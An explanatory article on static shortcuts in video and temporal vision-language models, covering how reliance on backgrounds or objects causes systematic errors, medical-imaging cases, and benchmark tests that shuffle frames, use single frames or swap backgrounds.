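# Finding static shortcuts in vision-language models before deployment

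## Static shortcuts and the errors they cause

Temporal vision-language models take a sequence of images and text, and people use them for tasks that depend on change across the sequence, such as naming the action in a video or judging from two chest X-rays whether pneumonia is improving. One such model, VideoCLIP-XL (2024), takes a clip and a list of possible actions and returns the action that fits best. It does worse on clips of people swinging on something when trees are in view, and its wrong answer tends to be "climbing tree". *TRoVe* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2025) describes the automatic search that found this pattern, which looks for features that a trained model relies on and that are associated with its errors.

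A *static feature* is something visible in a single image, such as a background, an object or a colour. A tree, for example, can stand behind a person who is climbing or a person who is swinging, and only the movement tells the two actions apart. A model has a *static shortcut* when it has learned to rely on a static feature for a task that requires judging change. Varma and colleagues call this a static feature bias. It causes *systematic errors*, which recur on inputs that share a recognisable feature, so a developer has some chance of finding that feature before anyone depends on the model.

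### How a model picks a label

VideoCLIP-XL is a *contrastive model*. It has one neural network that turns a video into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and another that does the same for text. Training brings the embedding of each video close to that of its own caption and pushes it away from the captions of other videos. To classify a new clip, the user writes every label into stock sentences such as "a video of a person [LABEL]" and computes a text embedding tₖ for each label k. The clip gets an embedding v. The model then compares directions by cosine similarity:

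sₖ = (v · tₖ) / (‖v‖ ‖tₖ‖)

The value is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The label with the highest similarity wins. Where a user wants probabilities, a function called softmax supplies them:

pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Here τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the probabilities separate. Suppose there are only two labels, with invented similarities of 0.30 for "climbing tree" and 0.27 for "swinging on something". At τ = 0.01, the ratio of their probabilities is e³, or about 20, so this small difference in similarity gives "climbing tree" a probability of 95%. The probabilities must also add up to one across the list, so the model produces an answer, possibly a confident one, even for a still photograph in which nobody moves.

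No term in this arithmetic represents motion. On Kinetics400, a benchmark with 400 classes of human action, Varma and colleagues fed each model eight frames per video. If the embedding of those frames mostly reflects foliage, it will lie near the embedding of the text "climbing tree" whatever the person is doing. Image-only contrastive models such as CLIP are the extreme case, because developers apply them to video by averaging the frame embeddings, and the average is the same whatever order the frames are in.

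A *video language model* takes a video and a question and writes an answer. *Video LLMs Must Not Ignore the Pixel Dynamics in Plain Sight* (Moezzi, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: a visual encoder, a fusion module that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. Most current designs borrow image encoders from the CLIP family, which process each frame separately. The fusion module is often a simple projection, which keeps objects and their most probable behaviour but loses the movement that exists only between frames. Moezzi and colleagues call this "static-cue dominance".

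The language model adds a second source of error, its knowledge of how events usually go. Moezzi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, a generated video of a Newton's cradle in which the last ball stays still after the impact. The model described the ball swinging out. Static appearance may have contributed, but knowledge of how a Newton's cradle usually behaves is enough to explain the answer. This makes a video language model's mistakes harder to trace to a feature in the picture. Evidence from contrastive models also does not automatically apply to video language models, or the reverse. Moezzi and colleagues list TRoVe among the demonstrations of static-cue dominance in video language models, but the seven released temporal models that Varma and colleagues examined in TRoVe were all contrastive.

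### How a correlation becomes an error

Static shortcuts are a form of *shortcut learning*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In its toy example, a small network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would each have separated the training pictures, so the network could not have determined from the data alone which feature the experimenters intended it to use.

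The same thing can happen with trees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 training videos each carry one of two labels, and consider a rule that checks only for trees.

| Action in the video | Trees visible | Videos | Answer of the trees-only rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing tree | Yes | 500 | Climbing tree | 500 |
| Climbing tree | No | 0 | – | – |
| Swinging on something | Yes | 50 | Climbing tree | 0 |
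| Swinging on something | No | 450 | Swinging on something | 450 |

The rule is right on 950 of 1,000 videos. Breaking the score down by label hardly helps, since the rule is still right on 90% of the swinging videos. The failure shows only in a *slice*, a group of examples that share a feature. On swinging videos with trees, the rule's accuracy is zero, and it gives the same wrong answer every time.

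A second model that classifies videos by their movement might be right 94% of the time in every row. On a test set with the same proportions as the table, it scores one point lower than the trees-only rule, so a developer who picks the higher score picks the shortcut. If both models are then used in a wooded park, where 400 of every 500 swinging videos have trees, the motion model stays at 94%. The trees-only rule falls to 60%, because the row it gets wrong has grown from 50 videos to 400.

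Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, distinguish signal from bias in terms of intervention. The signal is what makes the input an instance of its class. The bias is a cue that occurs with the class in the data but could change without changing the class. For example, a frog moved from a swamp to a desert is still a frog. They call the hard case cross-bias generalisation, where deployment has the same backgrounds and classes as training but pairs them differently. The wooded park is close to this case, though it also has more trees overall.

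Training settles on the trees, even though the movement is there in the frames, partly because the trees are nearly enough to predict the label. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, gives each example a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right label. A model that guesses evenly between the two labels has a loss of 0.693 per video. A model that knows only about trees does best by giving "climbing tree" a probability of 500/550 when it detects them, which brings its average loss down to 0.168. Trees alone therefore remove about three quarters of the loss. Learning motion can only reduce the remaining quarter, and a large network can also reduce it by memorising the fifty exceptions. Bahng and colleagues argue that a model in this position has little incentive to learn the intended task even when it has the capacity for it.

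Some cues are also easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace this to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure. Their star-and-moon network could learn the location shortcut because it was fully connected. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, could not have. The common architecture for video favours static cues, since its encoder processes frames one by one, capturing objects such as trees directly but leaving later stages to reconstruct movement. Captions probably favour static cues too, because a contrastive model can usually tell a video's own caption from those of a few hundred unrelated videos by the scene alone.

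In medicine, training data often doesn't show change over time. *CheXTemporal* (2026), which introduces a dataset of paired chest X-rays, notes that many vision-language models train on single images matched with reports, without explicit supervision for such change. *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* (2026) observes that most medical foundation models analyse radiographs in isolation.

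More data does not reliably prevent shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues point out that regularities persist in large datasets; if cows mostly stand on grass, a bigger dataset contains more cows on grass. According to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), modern pretrained image encoders reduce the number of examples a medical classifier needs and improve its overall performance, but do not solve shortcut learning.

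### When a static cue is good evidence

A model should not ignore trees, because they are evidence of climbing. In the invented table, half of all videos show climbing, but among those with trees the share is 91%, so a person who saw only one frame with a tree in it could reasonably guess climbing. In the wooded park the share drops to 56%, so a tree is still informative there, but much less so. The model's mistake is to treat the tree as decisive when the rest of the sequence would show whether the action is climbing.

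Some actions can be recognised from a single frame. In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) built two small test sets from UCF101, a standard collection of action videos. One has 13 classes that people recognise easily even when the frames are in random order, and the other has 13 that people find hard to recognise without seeing several frames. Answering from the scenery is sensible on the first set but is a shortcut on the second.

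Labels can also be misleading. Varma and colleagues found that ViCLIP-L, another contrastive video model, often answers "springboard diving" or "jumping into pool" for clips labeled "somersaulting" when a swimming pool is in view. The dataset counts these answers as errors, but a person who somersaults off a springboard is also diving, and Varma and colleagues concede that the answers are not necessarily wrong. When an error recurs with a static feature, someone therefore still needs to look at the clips before calling it a shortcut.

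A model's embedding can also contain a cue that its answer does not depend on. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, distinguishes *cue encoding* from *cue reliance*, and recommends testing for reliance by altering the suspect feature while keeping the clinical content fixed, then checking whether the prediction changes. The review also warns against deleting cues indiscriminately. A hospital's scanner type may correlate with both image artefacts and the severity of its patients' disease, so a model forced to disregard the scanner can lose real evidence along with the shortcut.

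### Why to look before deployment

Developers normally split one collection of examples at random. They train the model on most of them and test it on a *validation set*, labelled examples kept out of training. Because the split is random, the validation set has the same mix of trees and actions as the training set, so a model that relies on the trees looks as good on average as it did in training. Its errors become frequent only when the setting changes, which for a finished product usually happens in use. The two best-documented cases come from medical imaging. Both involve classifiers of single images, with no text or sequence, but they show how large the gap between performance in validation and in use can get.

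In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It was trained on a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that most of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The dataset had no label for drains, so the radiologist added one to the test images. The study measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

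The detector's average performance looked respectable because 80% of the positive test cases had drains. It performed worst on untreated patients, for whom detection matters most because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Patients with drains are already in treatment and usually out of danger.

The comparison does not prove that the drain alone caused the gap, because the scans with drains also had better labels, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention. The absolute figures also deserve some caution. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the dataset's labels came from radiology reports rather than from checking each image. Later work strengthens the case for a real shortcut. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known difference in pneumothorax detection between men and women, who differ in how often their scans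 show drains. The difference was significant before the researchers balanced the data for drains, but not afterward, and they attribute a large part of the original gap to the drain shortcut.

Breaking results down by age, sex or hospital would not have exposed the drains directly, because nobody had recorded them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues more generally that the standard medical audit can only find failures that match a column in the hospital's tables.

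The second case dates from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt the kind of detector that many groups were then publishing. According to their 2020 preprint, these groups had typically taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their healthy images from another. DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset copied this pattern, with 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, medical or not, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

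The detector reached an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same two sources, but DeGrave and colleagues measured 0.76 on X-rays from a hospital system in Valencia, Spain. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the first collection gave a similar drop, from 0.995 to 0.70, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region. One cue they found was the laterality marker, the letter that technicians place on an X-ray to show left or right, whose style differed between sources. Replacing the marker on one negative image with one from a positive image raised the model's estimated probability of a positive from about one in a million to one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

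The same loss of performance appeared with simpler models and with stricter labels that counted only patients in whom a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19, so shortcuts are the most likely explanation. Models could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at old ones. If COVID-19 is correlated with either cue in both places, a detector can use that cue and still pass a test at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external testing alone may miss a badly behaved model.

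### Video and repeated scans

The closest recent case from video concerns gallbladder surgery. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) studied models that mark where a surgeon can safely cut and where cutting is likely to injure the patient. Their dataset held 2,627 annotated images from 289 operations at 136 institutions. Surgeons keep their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it, so both instruments and brightness predict the safe zone in the recordings. To test whether the models relied on the light, the researchers artificially brightened parts of each image and compared the predictions. Up to 5% of the pixels first marked as dangerous flipped to safe. To test the effect of instruments, they compared pairs of frames with a nearly still background and tools in different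 places, and the predictions shifted again. If a novice moved an instrument to the wrong place, the model could therefore mark that place as safe.

Protserov and colleagues knew of no earlier study devoted to shortcuts in surgical video. Their system processes one frame at a time and uses no text, so their study does not directly test temporal vision-language models. They simulated the changes in light and did not observe harm to any patient.

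The evidence on repeated scans comes from a vision-language model but is less specific about the cause. *CheXthought* (2026) describes a test in which models judged the course of a patient's disease from a series of chest X-rays. MedGemma 1.5, Google's open medical model, was right 59% of the time with the scans in their true order and 24% with the order reversed. This could happen if the model relied on some fixed feature of the scans, because reversing the series turns improvement into worsening but would not change the model's answer. It could also happen if the model gave the same stock story for every series. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it does not identify a feature. A different model trained on the CheXthought data scored 95% with the true order and 87% with the reversed order, so the task is feasible.

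Such checks are not yet routine. *Deep Learning for Longitudinal Medical Imaging* (2026), a review of work on repeated scans, found that 48% of the studies compared their model with one that used a single scan. Those that did reported a benefit from the extra scans. For the rest, readers cannot tell whether the earlier scans helped. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), based on a literature review and several rounds of expert consultation, lists spurious correlations among the common pitfalls in validating AI for surgical video.

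A developer who finds a shortcut before release can still collect the missing examples, choose another model or restrict the product's uses. After release, the first sign of the shortcut may be a missed pneumothorax. But checking early can reveal a shortcut only if the validation set contains some examples that break the correlation. In a validation set of 200 videos with the proportions of the invented table, about ten would show someone swinging near trees. If the model labelled all ten "climbing tree", that would be enough to raise suspicion. If the set contained no such videos, analysing the model's errors on it could not reveal the problem.

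## Experiments that remove or reorder time

Researchers can test whether a model uses change over time by removing that information and measuring how much its accuracy drops. They ask the model the same questions with the full video, the same frames in random order, a single frame, and no video. Shuffling removes the order of events but keeps every frame. A single frame keeps only static features. With no video, the model has only the question and the answer options, so any accuracy above chance comes from the text.

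### What the gaps measure

Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, defines two useful differences:

multi-frame gain = accuracy with the full video − accuracy with one frame

order gain = accuracy with the full video − accuracy with shuffled frames

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 200 questions with four options each.

| Input | Correct answers | Accuracy |
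|---|---|---|
| Full video | 140 | 70% |
| Shuffled frames | 124 | 62% |
| One frame | 110 | 55% |
| No video | 70 | 35% |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25% |

The multi-frame gain is 15 points and the order gain is 8. With text alone, the model scores 10 points above guessing, and adding a single frame raises the score by another 20. The model can therefore get 30 of its 45 points above guessing without any motion information.

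Some studies instead report the share of accuracy that remains, which here would be 55/70, or 79%, for the single frame. This understates the loss because guessing alone would score 25%. Measured above chance, accuracy falls from 45 points to 30, a loss of a third rather than about a fifth.

A gap is also a net figure, so the 15 points could mean that the full video turned 40 wrong answers into right ones and 10 right answers into wrong ones. Rahman calls questions like those 40 "motion-dependent" for the model being tested. The gap can also depend on which frame the model sees. Rahman used the first frame of each clip, which gives away the answer to some questions about which event came first, so a further check used a later frame.

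### From motion removal to single-frame training

Removing motion can damage a video in other ways. A classifier trained on moving clips may do badly on a frozen one because it has never seen such an input, which would lead the experimenter to overestimate how much it relied on motion. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, built two tools to reduce this problem, a generator that fills in a clip without knowing its action class and a selector that picks informative frames. These tools cut the estimated effect of motion from 25% to 6% on UCF101 and from 15% to 5% on Kinetics. Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Only Time Can Tell*, used shuffling to find actions that time helps distinguish, such as yawning, sneezing and crying.

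A single frame can also do badly because it is blurred or shows only the floor. *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues, 2022) introduced the *atemporal probe* to find a good one. The probe samples a few frames at random and turns each into an embedding with CLIP. It passes these embeddings and the question's embedding to a small transformer, without any information about the order of the frames. The transformer scores every frame, and the probe keeps one. It then picks the answer whose embedding is closest to that frame's original CLIP embedding. Training changes only the part that chooses the frame and leaves CLIP's weights fixed.

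| Benchmark | CLIP with one frame | Atemporal probe | Best video model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT-MC | 84.8% | 93.2% | 92.1% |
| How2QA | 50.1% | 65.1% | 60.9% |
| NExT-QA | 43.7% | 49.2% | 50.4% |

On the first two benchmarks, one well-chosen frame beat models that processed whole videos. Many counting questions in How2QA needed only a frame that showed enough of the items. NExT-QA was designed to test causal and temporal understanding, but the probe nearly matched the video model on it. The probe was slightly ahead on causal questions (48.3% against 46.8%) and behind on temporal ones (46.7% against 52.1%). Because the probe looks at several frames before choosing one, its score estimates the accuracy possible with the best available frame, which is higher than a system with only one frame would reach.

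Buch and colleagues then used a group of probes to pick out the hard questions in NExT-QA. The probe scored 20.2% on these questions, where chance is 20%, largely because of how they were selected. But a video model with motion features still scored 44.1% on them, so looking at more than one frame did help on part of the benchmark.

Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, removed time from training instead. Their model, Singularity, saw one random frame per video at each training step. At test time it received 12 frames, or 32 for longer videos, encoded each one separately and combined them into one answer. On DiDeMo, where the task is to find the video that a paragraph describes, Singularity ranked the right video first 47.4% of the time. AlignPrompt, which used the same amount of pretraining data but trained on eight frames at a time,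 reached 35.9%. With roughly three times as much pretraining data, Singularity scored 41.5% on MSRVTT, close to the 42.0% of CLIP4Clip, which trained on 12 frames and still used far more pretraining data than Singularity.

These results show that a model could match or beat the leading systems without having had the chance to learn what changes between frames. They do not show that one frame is enough to find the right video, because Singularity looked at many frames during the test. Lei and colleagues responded with two new retrieval tasks, one with descriptions that name the action but no object, as in "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it", and one with descriptions that name both.

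### How much of today's benchmarks survives

Four years later the problem was still widespread. *Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) examined 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks with six tests. Three tests gave the models no images, only the question alone, the question with a transcript of the speech, or the question with captions of the video. The other three used the middle frame, shuffled frames, or CLIP-type models that matched individual frames to the answers. Each test used three models and flagged a question only if all three answered it correctly. For every test except the CLIP one, the models were Eagle2.5, Qwen3-VL, and either Qwen2.5-VL or VideoAuto-R1.

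Lim and colleagues concluded that 54% of the questions were solvable without visual input or temporal context. The share ranged from 32% in MINERVA to 76% in VideoMME. It was 45% even in TVBench, whose designers had tried to block single-frame and shuffling shortcuts.

Some questions must have been flagged because of lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among four options, all three would be right on one question in 64, and six such tests would flag about 9% of the questions by luck. Models with similar habits would agree more often. But the result does not depend much on which models are used. When Lim and colleagues swapped in other, mostly weaker models, they flagged about half of the questions, with a 90% overlap.

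On the questions that remained, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.7% and GPT-4o scored 27.5%, barely above the chance level of 25.6%. These scores are low partly because the filter removed questions that models get right. But Lim and colleagues checked whether they had simply collected the hardest questions, and found that their set had only a 44.6% overlap with the questions that three strong models all got wrong.

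*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger audit, covering 115 benchmarks with newer models. The full-video score usually came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, given 32 frames. On 35 benchmarks, methods that saw no frames came within five points of that score. Some of these methods used the question and options, while others used only the options or the answers to similar questions. This happened on 34% of the benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, compared with 19% of older ones. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now help write many questions, leave clues in the wording.

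Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy surprisingly little. On the 51 benchmarks with the relevant tests, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were out of order, and 78% when they saw only one continuous tenth of the video. Both figures include correct answers that models could have guessed. On six of 15 benchmarks whose creators claim to test temporal reasoning, models kept more than 90% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled.

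### Guessing from text

A model that can answer from the text alone will also pass the single-frame test, so its score can look like evidence of a static shortcut even when the model ignored the picture. In Video-Oasis, Qwen3-VL scored 36% with no video, 40% with the middle frame and 51% with shuffled frames, so the single frame added only four points to the text-only score. Across 78 benchmarks in the Video-Index audit, single-frame scores exceeded text-only scores by a median of just 3.3 points.

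The no-video test is needed to interpret the others. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored up to 50% on NExT-QA without any video, about the same as the atemporal probe scored with one frame. If GPT-4o also scored 50% with one frame, we couldn't tell from that score whether it had used the frame.

*DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) applies this logic to individual questions. GPT-4o attempted each question with no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames. It made five attempts under each condition, with the answer options rearranged, and passed only if all five answers were right. Questions it passed with no frames form a separate group. The rest are labelled "semantic" if it passed with one frame or shuffled frames, and "temporal" if it passed only with ordered frames. Because the labels are based on GPT-4o's results, they might differ for another model.

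Another solution is to use video clips instead of text as the answer options. In *TempCloze* (Pei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model sees the beginning and end of a video and must choose the missing middle from four clips of the same video. Each of the 1,521 videos has three sets of wrong options. One set shows different events, another shows almost the right stretch but shifted or widened, and the last plays the right stretch backwards, out of order or with a part repeated. ByteDance's Seed1.8 did best among 31 models, averaging 89% with its reasoning mode on. GPT-5.4 averaged 57%, many smaller open models scored around the 25% expected from guessing, and people scored 97% on a sample of 100 videos.

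Commercial models did worst on the shifted clips, averaging 48% accuracy, compared with 71% on different events and 68% on altered playback. A reversed clip contains the same pictures as the correct one, so Seed1.8's 94% on altered playback is good evidence that it can use order. However, a model might still compare only still images, matching the last frame before the gap to the first frame of each option. Pei and colleagues therefore added a separate check on the frames at the boundary.

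A model that can guess answers from text may still use a video when it has one. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about the order of steps in cooking videos. It kept the questions the same but replaced the video with a black screen, an unrelated video, or the original with its steps rearranged. The correct response to a black screen was to decline to answer, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did only 9% of the time. But when the steps were rearranged, it reported the new order correctly 69% of the time. GPT-5-nano declined to answer 57% of the time with the black screen, but reported the rearranged order correctly only 25% of the time. A developer who used only the black-screen test would have picked GPT-5-nano, the model that makes less use of what happens in the video.

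The gap between video and text is now large for the strongest models of late 2026. Song and colleagues tested several of these models on 840 questions chosen to resist shortcuts. In the table, the agents could use software tools to select frames and zoom in, while the other models received a fixed set of frames.

| System | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, agent | 79.3% | 18.7% |
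| Claude Fable 5.1, agent | 71.5% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, agent | 70.6% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 56.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fixed frames | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| People | 55.0% | 17.5% |

The text-only scores are low partly because the selection removed questions that models could answer from text. Qwen3-VL-8B is at a particular disadvantage because Song and colleagues used it to filter the questions. Still, GPT-6 Astra scores 61 points higher with the video, so it clearly uses the video. The comparison does not show how much of that gain comes from movement and how much from finding the right still frame.

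### Order from the pixels or from the positions

Rahman found that shuffling frames can lower a model's score even if the model does not follow the change from one frame to the next. A video language model receives the order of the frames in more than one way. The pixels show events unfolding, and the model also attaches a *positional encoding* to each frame, a numerical code for its place in the sequence. The two normally agree, but Rahman made them conflict by playing the frames backwards while giving each frame its original position.

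Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, two families of open models, responded very differently. The table covers 232 TVBench questions about which way something moves. The chance level is 25%.

| Model | Ordinary backward video: answers with backward event | Conflict: answers with backward event | Conflict: answers with forward event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2 8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

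Both models can describe a backward video when its positions match. When the positions conflict with the video, Qwen3-VL mostly follows the pixels, while Molmo2 describes a forward event that the video doesn't show. The frames are identical in the two conditions, so only the positions can have changed Molmo2's answer.

The usual tests do not reveal this difference. On TempCompass, another benchmark of temporal questions, both families have a multi-frame gain of just over 20 points and an order gain of about 16. Scrambling only the positions, with the pixels in the right order, lowers Molmo2's score nearly as much as shuffling the frames does, but lowers Qwen3-VL's by only three to six points. Rahman likens Molmo2's behaviour to treating the video as a bag of frames, except that each frame carries a number. Molmo2 may recognise a series of still states and use the numbers to put them in order.

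The positions are correct in ordinary use, so this is not an error in itself. Rahman warns that the conflict test does not estimate how often models fail on natural videos. All seven models in the study have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The test also requires access to a model's internals, so it cannot be run on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### A flaw in the benchmark or a flaw in the model

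High single-frame accuracy shows that a benchmark is flawed, because its questions can be answered without the ability it is meant to test. It does not show that a model is flawed in the sense of relying on the wrong evidence. In the invented example of the trees, a rule that checks only for trees scores 95% with the full video and 95% with one frame. A model that judges by movement when it can, and by trees when it has only a still, scores 94% with the full video and 95% with one frame. Both have a multi-frame gain of about zero, but with the full video the trees-only rule gets every clip of someone swinging near trees wrong, while the other model gets 94% of them right.

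Shuffling results are just as hard to interpret. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's score on one set of emotion videos rose slightly when the frames were shuffled, from 0.245 to 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-VL also improved slightly on another set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost a little. The paper takes this as definitive evidence that Qwen3-VL treats a video as an unordered bag of frames. Specialised emotion classifiers without a language model lost much more, so the order of the frames probably does carry useful information, although the unnatural input may also have lowered those classifiers' scores.

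Rahman's results show that the conclusion about Qwen3-VL is too broad, because this family of models can use order for one task and not need it for another. Shuffling lowered the models' scores by 37 points on TempCompass questions about how an object changes, such as in colour, but by one point on questions about which action takes place.

Shuffling might have no effect for other reasons. If a model already scores at chance, shuffling won't lower its score. A model might also work out the original order from the pictures. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out that physical states can reveal what came first. A whole egg presumably comes before a broken one, wherever the two frames appear. In that case the model has understood the change, but the shuffling test doesn't detect this.

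A model's failure is better evidence of a flaw when the experimenter knows that the video contains the information needed to answer. Sethuraman and colleagues split each frame into four mostly black frames, each showing different vertical strips of the picture. People could still answer almost all the questions they had answered correctly about the original videos, including 97% of the temporal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy dropped from 74% to 8%. Some models may have been unable to take in all the extra frames, but arranging the same four pieces in a single image restored most of the lost accuracy, so the main difficulty seems to be combining information across frames.

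The researchers also examined the internals of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose image encoder passes almost no information between groups of frames. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to recognise four camera movements, and its accuracy was only 39%, where chance is 25%. Accuracy was no better in later parts of the model, so the information was probably missing from the start. In other cases, the early stages did represent what was happening, but the signal faded in the later layers, where expectations about how events usually go can override it. The study tested 12 models, ranging from Qwen2-VL-2B to Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this internal analysis covers only the Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL families.

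Even when a model clearly fails one of these tests, a developer cannot tell which static feature is responsible. A model that scores the same with one frame as with the whole video may be using the trees, the sky, a rope or the person's clothes, and its score would be the same in each case. An average over thousands of questions also does not identify the few clips on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. To find the feature, the developer has to vary it while keeping the action the same, or compare nearly identical videos that have different answers. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends such comparisons to prevent models from answering from appearance alone.

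## Experiments that set scenery and objects against motion

To test whether trees cause a model to answer "climbing tree", an experimenter can cut the moving figure of a person on a swing out of a video and paste it onto a street. The action stays the same, so if the answer changes, something in the edit caused the change. A stricter test uses a background that suggests a different action. If the person swings beside a swimming pool, the answer "swinging on something" matches the person's motion, "jumping into pool" matches the background, and any other answer matches neither.

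These experiments give the most direct evidence that a static feature causes a prediction. If an experimenter changes only the background and the prediction changes, nothing that stayed with the person can explain the difference.

### New backgrounds and frozen people

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, built two sets of test videos this way. SCUBA videos keep the moving person and replace the background. For each frame t, a mask mₜ has the value 1 on the pixels that show the person and 0 elsewhere, and the new frame is:

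new frame = mₜ × original frame + (1 − mₜ) × background image

In a SCUBA video, the same still image fills the background of every frame. Some of the images are photographs of places, some are computer-generated scenes in various painting styles, and some are random wavy stripes. Li and colleagues made each SCUFO video by repeating one frame of a SCUBA video. A SCUFO video has neither the original background nor any motion, so a model can only recognise the action from how the person and any nearby objects look.

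To check that the actions were still visible, online workers watched edited videos and answered whether the moving parts showed a named action. The majority of three workers said yes for 85% of the videos made from Kinetics-400, 86% of those from HMDB51, a smaller collection, and 96% of those from UCF101. Most of the edited videos therefore still contain the action, but these percentages can't be compared with a model's accuracy, because confirming a named action is much easier than picking one from 400. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on scene features alone. Its accuracy on the edited Kinetics videos was six to eight times lower than on the originals, so the edit had removed most of the useful scenery.

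The table gives accuracy on Kinetics for four models without any repair. The last column counts videos that the model got right when the person moved and wrong when the person was frozen.

| Model | Original videos | New background (SCUBA) | New background, frozen (SCUFO) | Right only when moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 71.1% | 37.4% | 17.2% | 22.8% |
| Swin-T | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.9% |
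| X-CLIP | 84.1% | 56.1% | 33.5% | 25.3% |
| UniformerV2 | 87.8% | 68.5% | 44.0% | 27.0% |

TSM, a video classifier with a fixed list of labels, lost almost half its accuracy on new backgrounds. It also classified 17% of the motionless videos correctly, compared with 0.25% for random guessing among 400 labels. TSM and Swin-T are now mainly of historical interest. X-CLIP and UniformerV2 are closer to the models people use today because both build on pretraining with images and text.

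These two models do much better on new backgrounds but only slightly better in the last column, which gives the share of videos that a model gets right only when the person moves. From TSM to UniformerV2, accuracy on SCUBA rises by 31 points and that share rises by four. Of the SCUBA videos that X-CLIP got right, it also got 55% right with the person frozen, compared with 39% for TSM. Much of X-CLIP's success on new backgrounds therefore needs no motion. X-CLIP may still use motion, because the last column excludes videos that a model gets right both with and without it.

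A still figure, such as someone with a golf club raised behind their head, can be good evidence of an action. To make the foreground conflict with itself, Li and colleagues added a motionless person from a video of a different action to the videos with striped backgrounds. TSM's accuracy on Kinetics dropped from 34% to 20%. When Swin-T had to choose between the two people's actions, it chose the frozen person's 27% of the time. The frozen person provides no evidence of what the moving person is doing, though some of these errors may come from confusion about having a second person in the picture.

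### Swapping people between backgrounds

Stripes and random places rarely suggest a specific action. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, used backgrounds that do. Their videos come from HAT, a toolkit that supplies cut-out people from Kinetics videos, along with the backgrounds those videos have once software has erased the people and filled the gaps. In each test video, a person from one class appears on the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Zhou and colleagues report two rates:

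swap human accuracy = share of videos where the model names the person's action

swap background error = share of videos where the model names the background's action

With all 400 Kinetics labels to choose from, CLIP predicted the person's action 4.3% of the time and the background's action 15.1% of the time. For SigLIP2, a newer contrastive image model, the rates were 4.1% and 20.0%. Most predictions matched neither the person nor the background.

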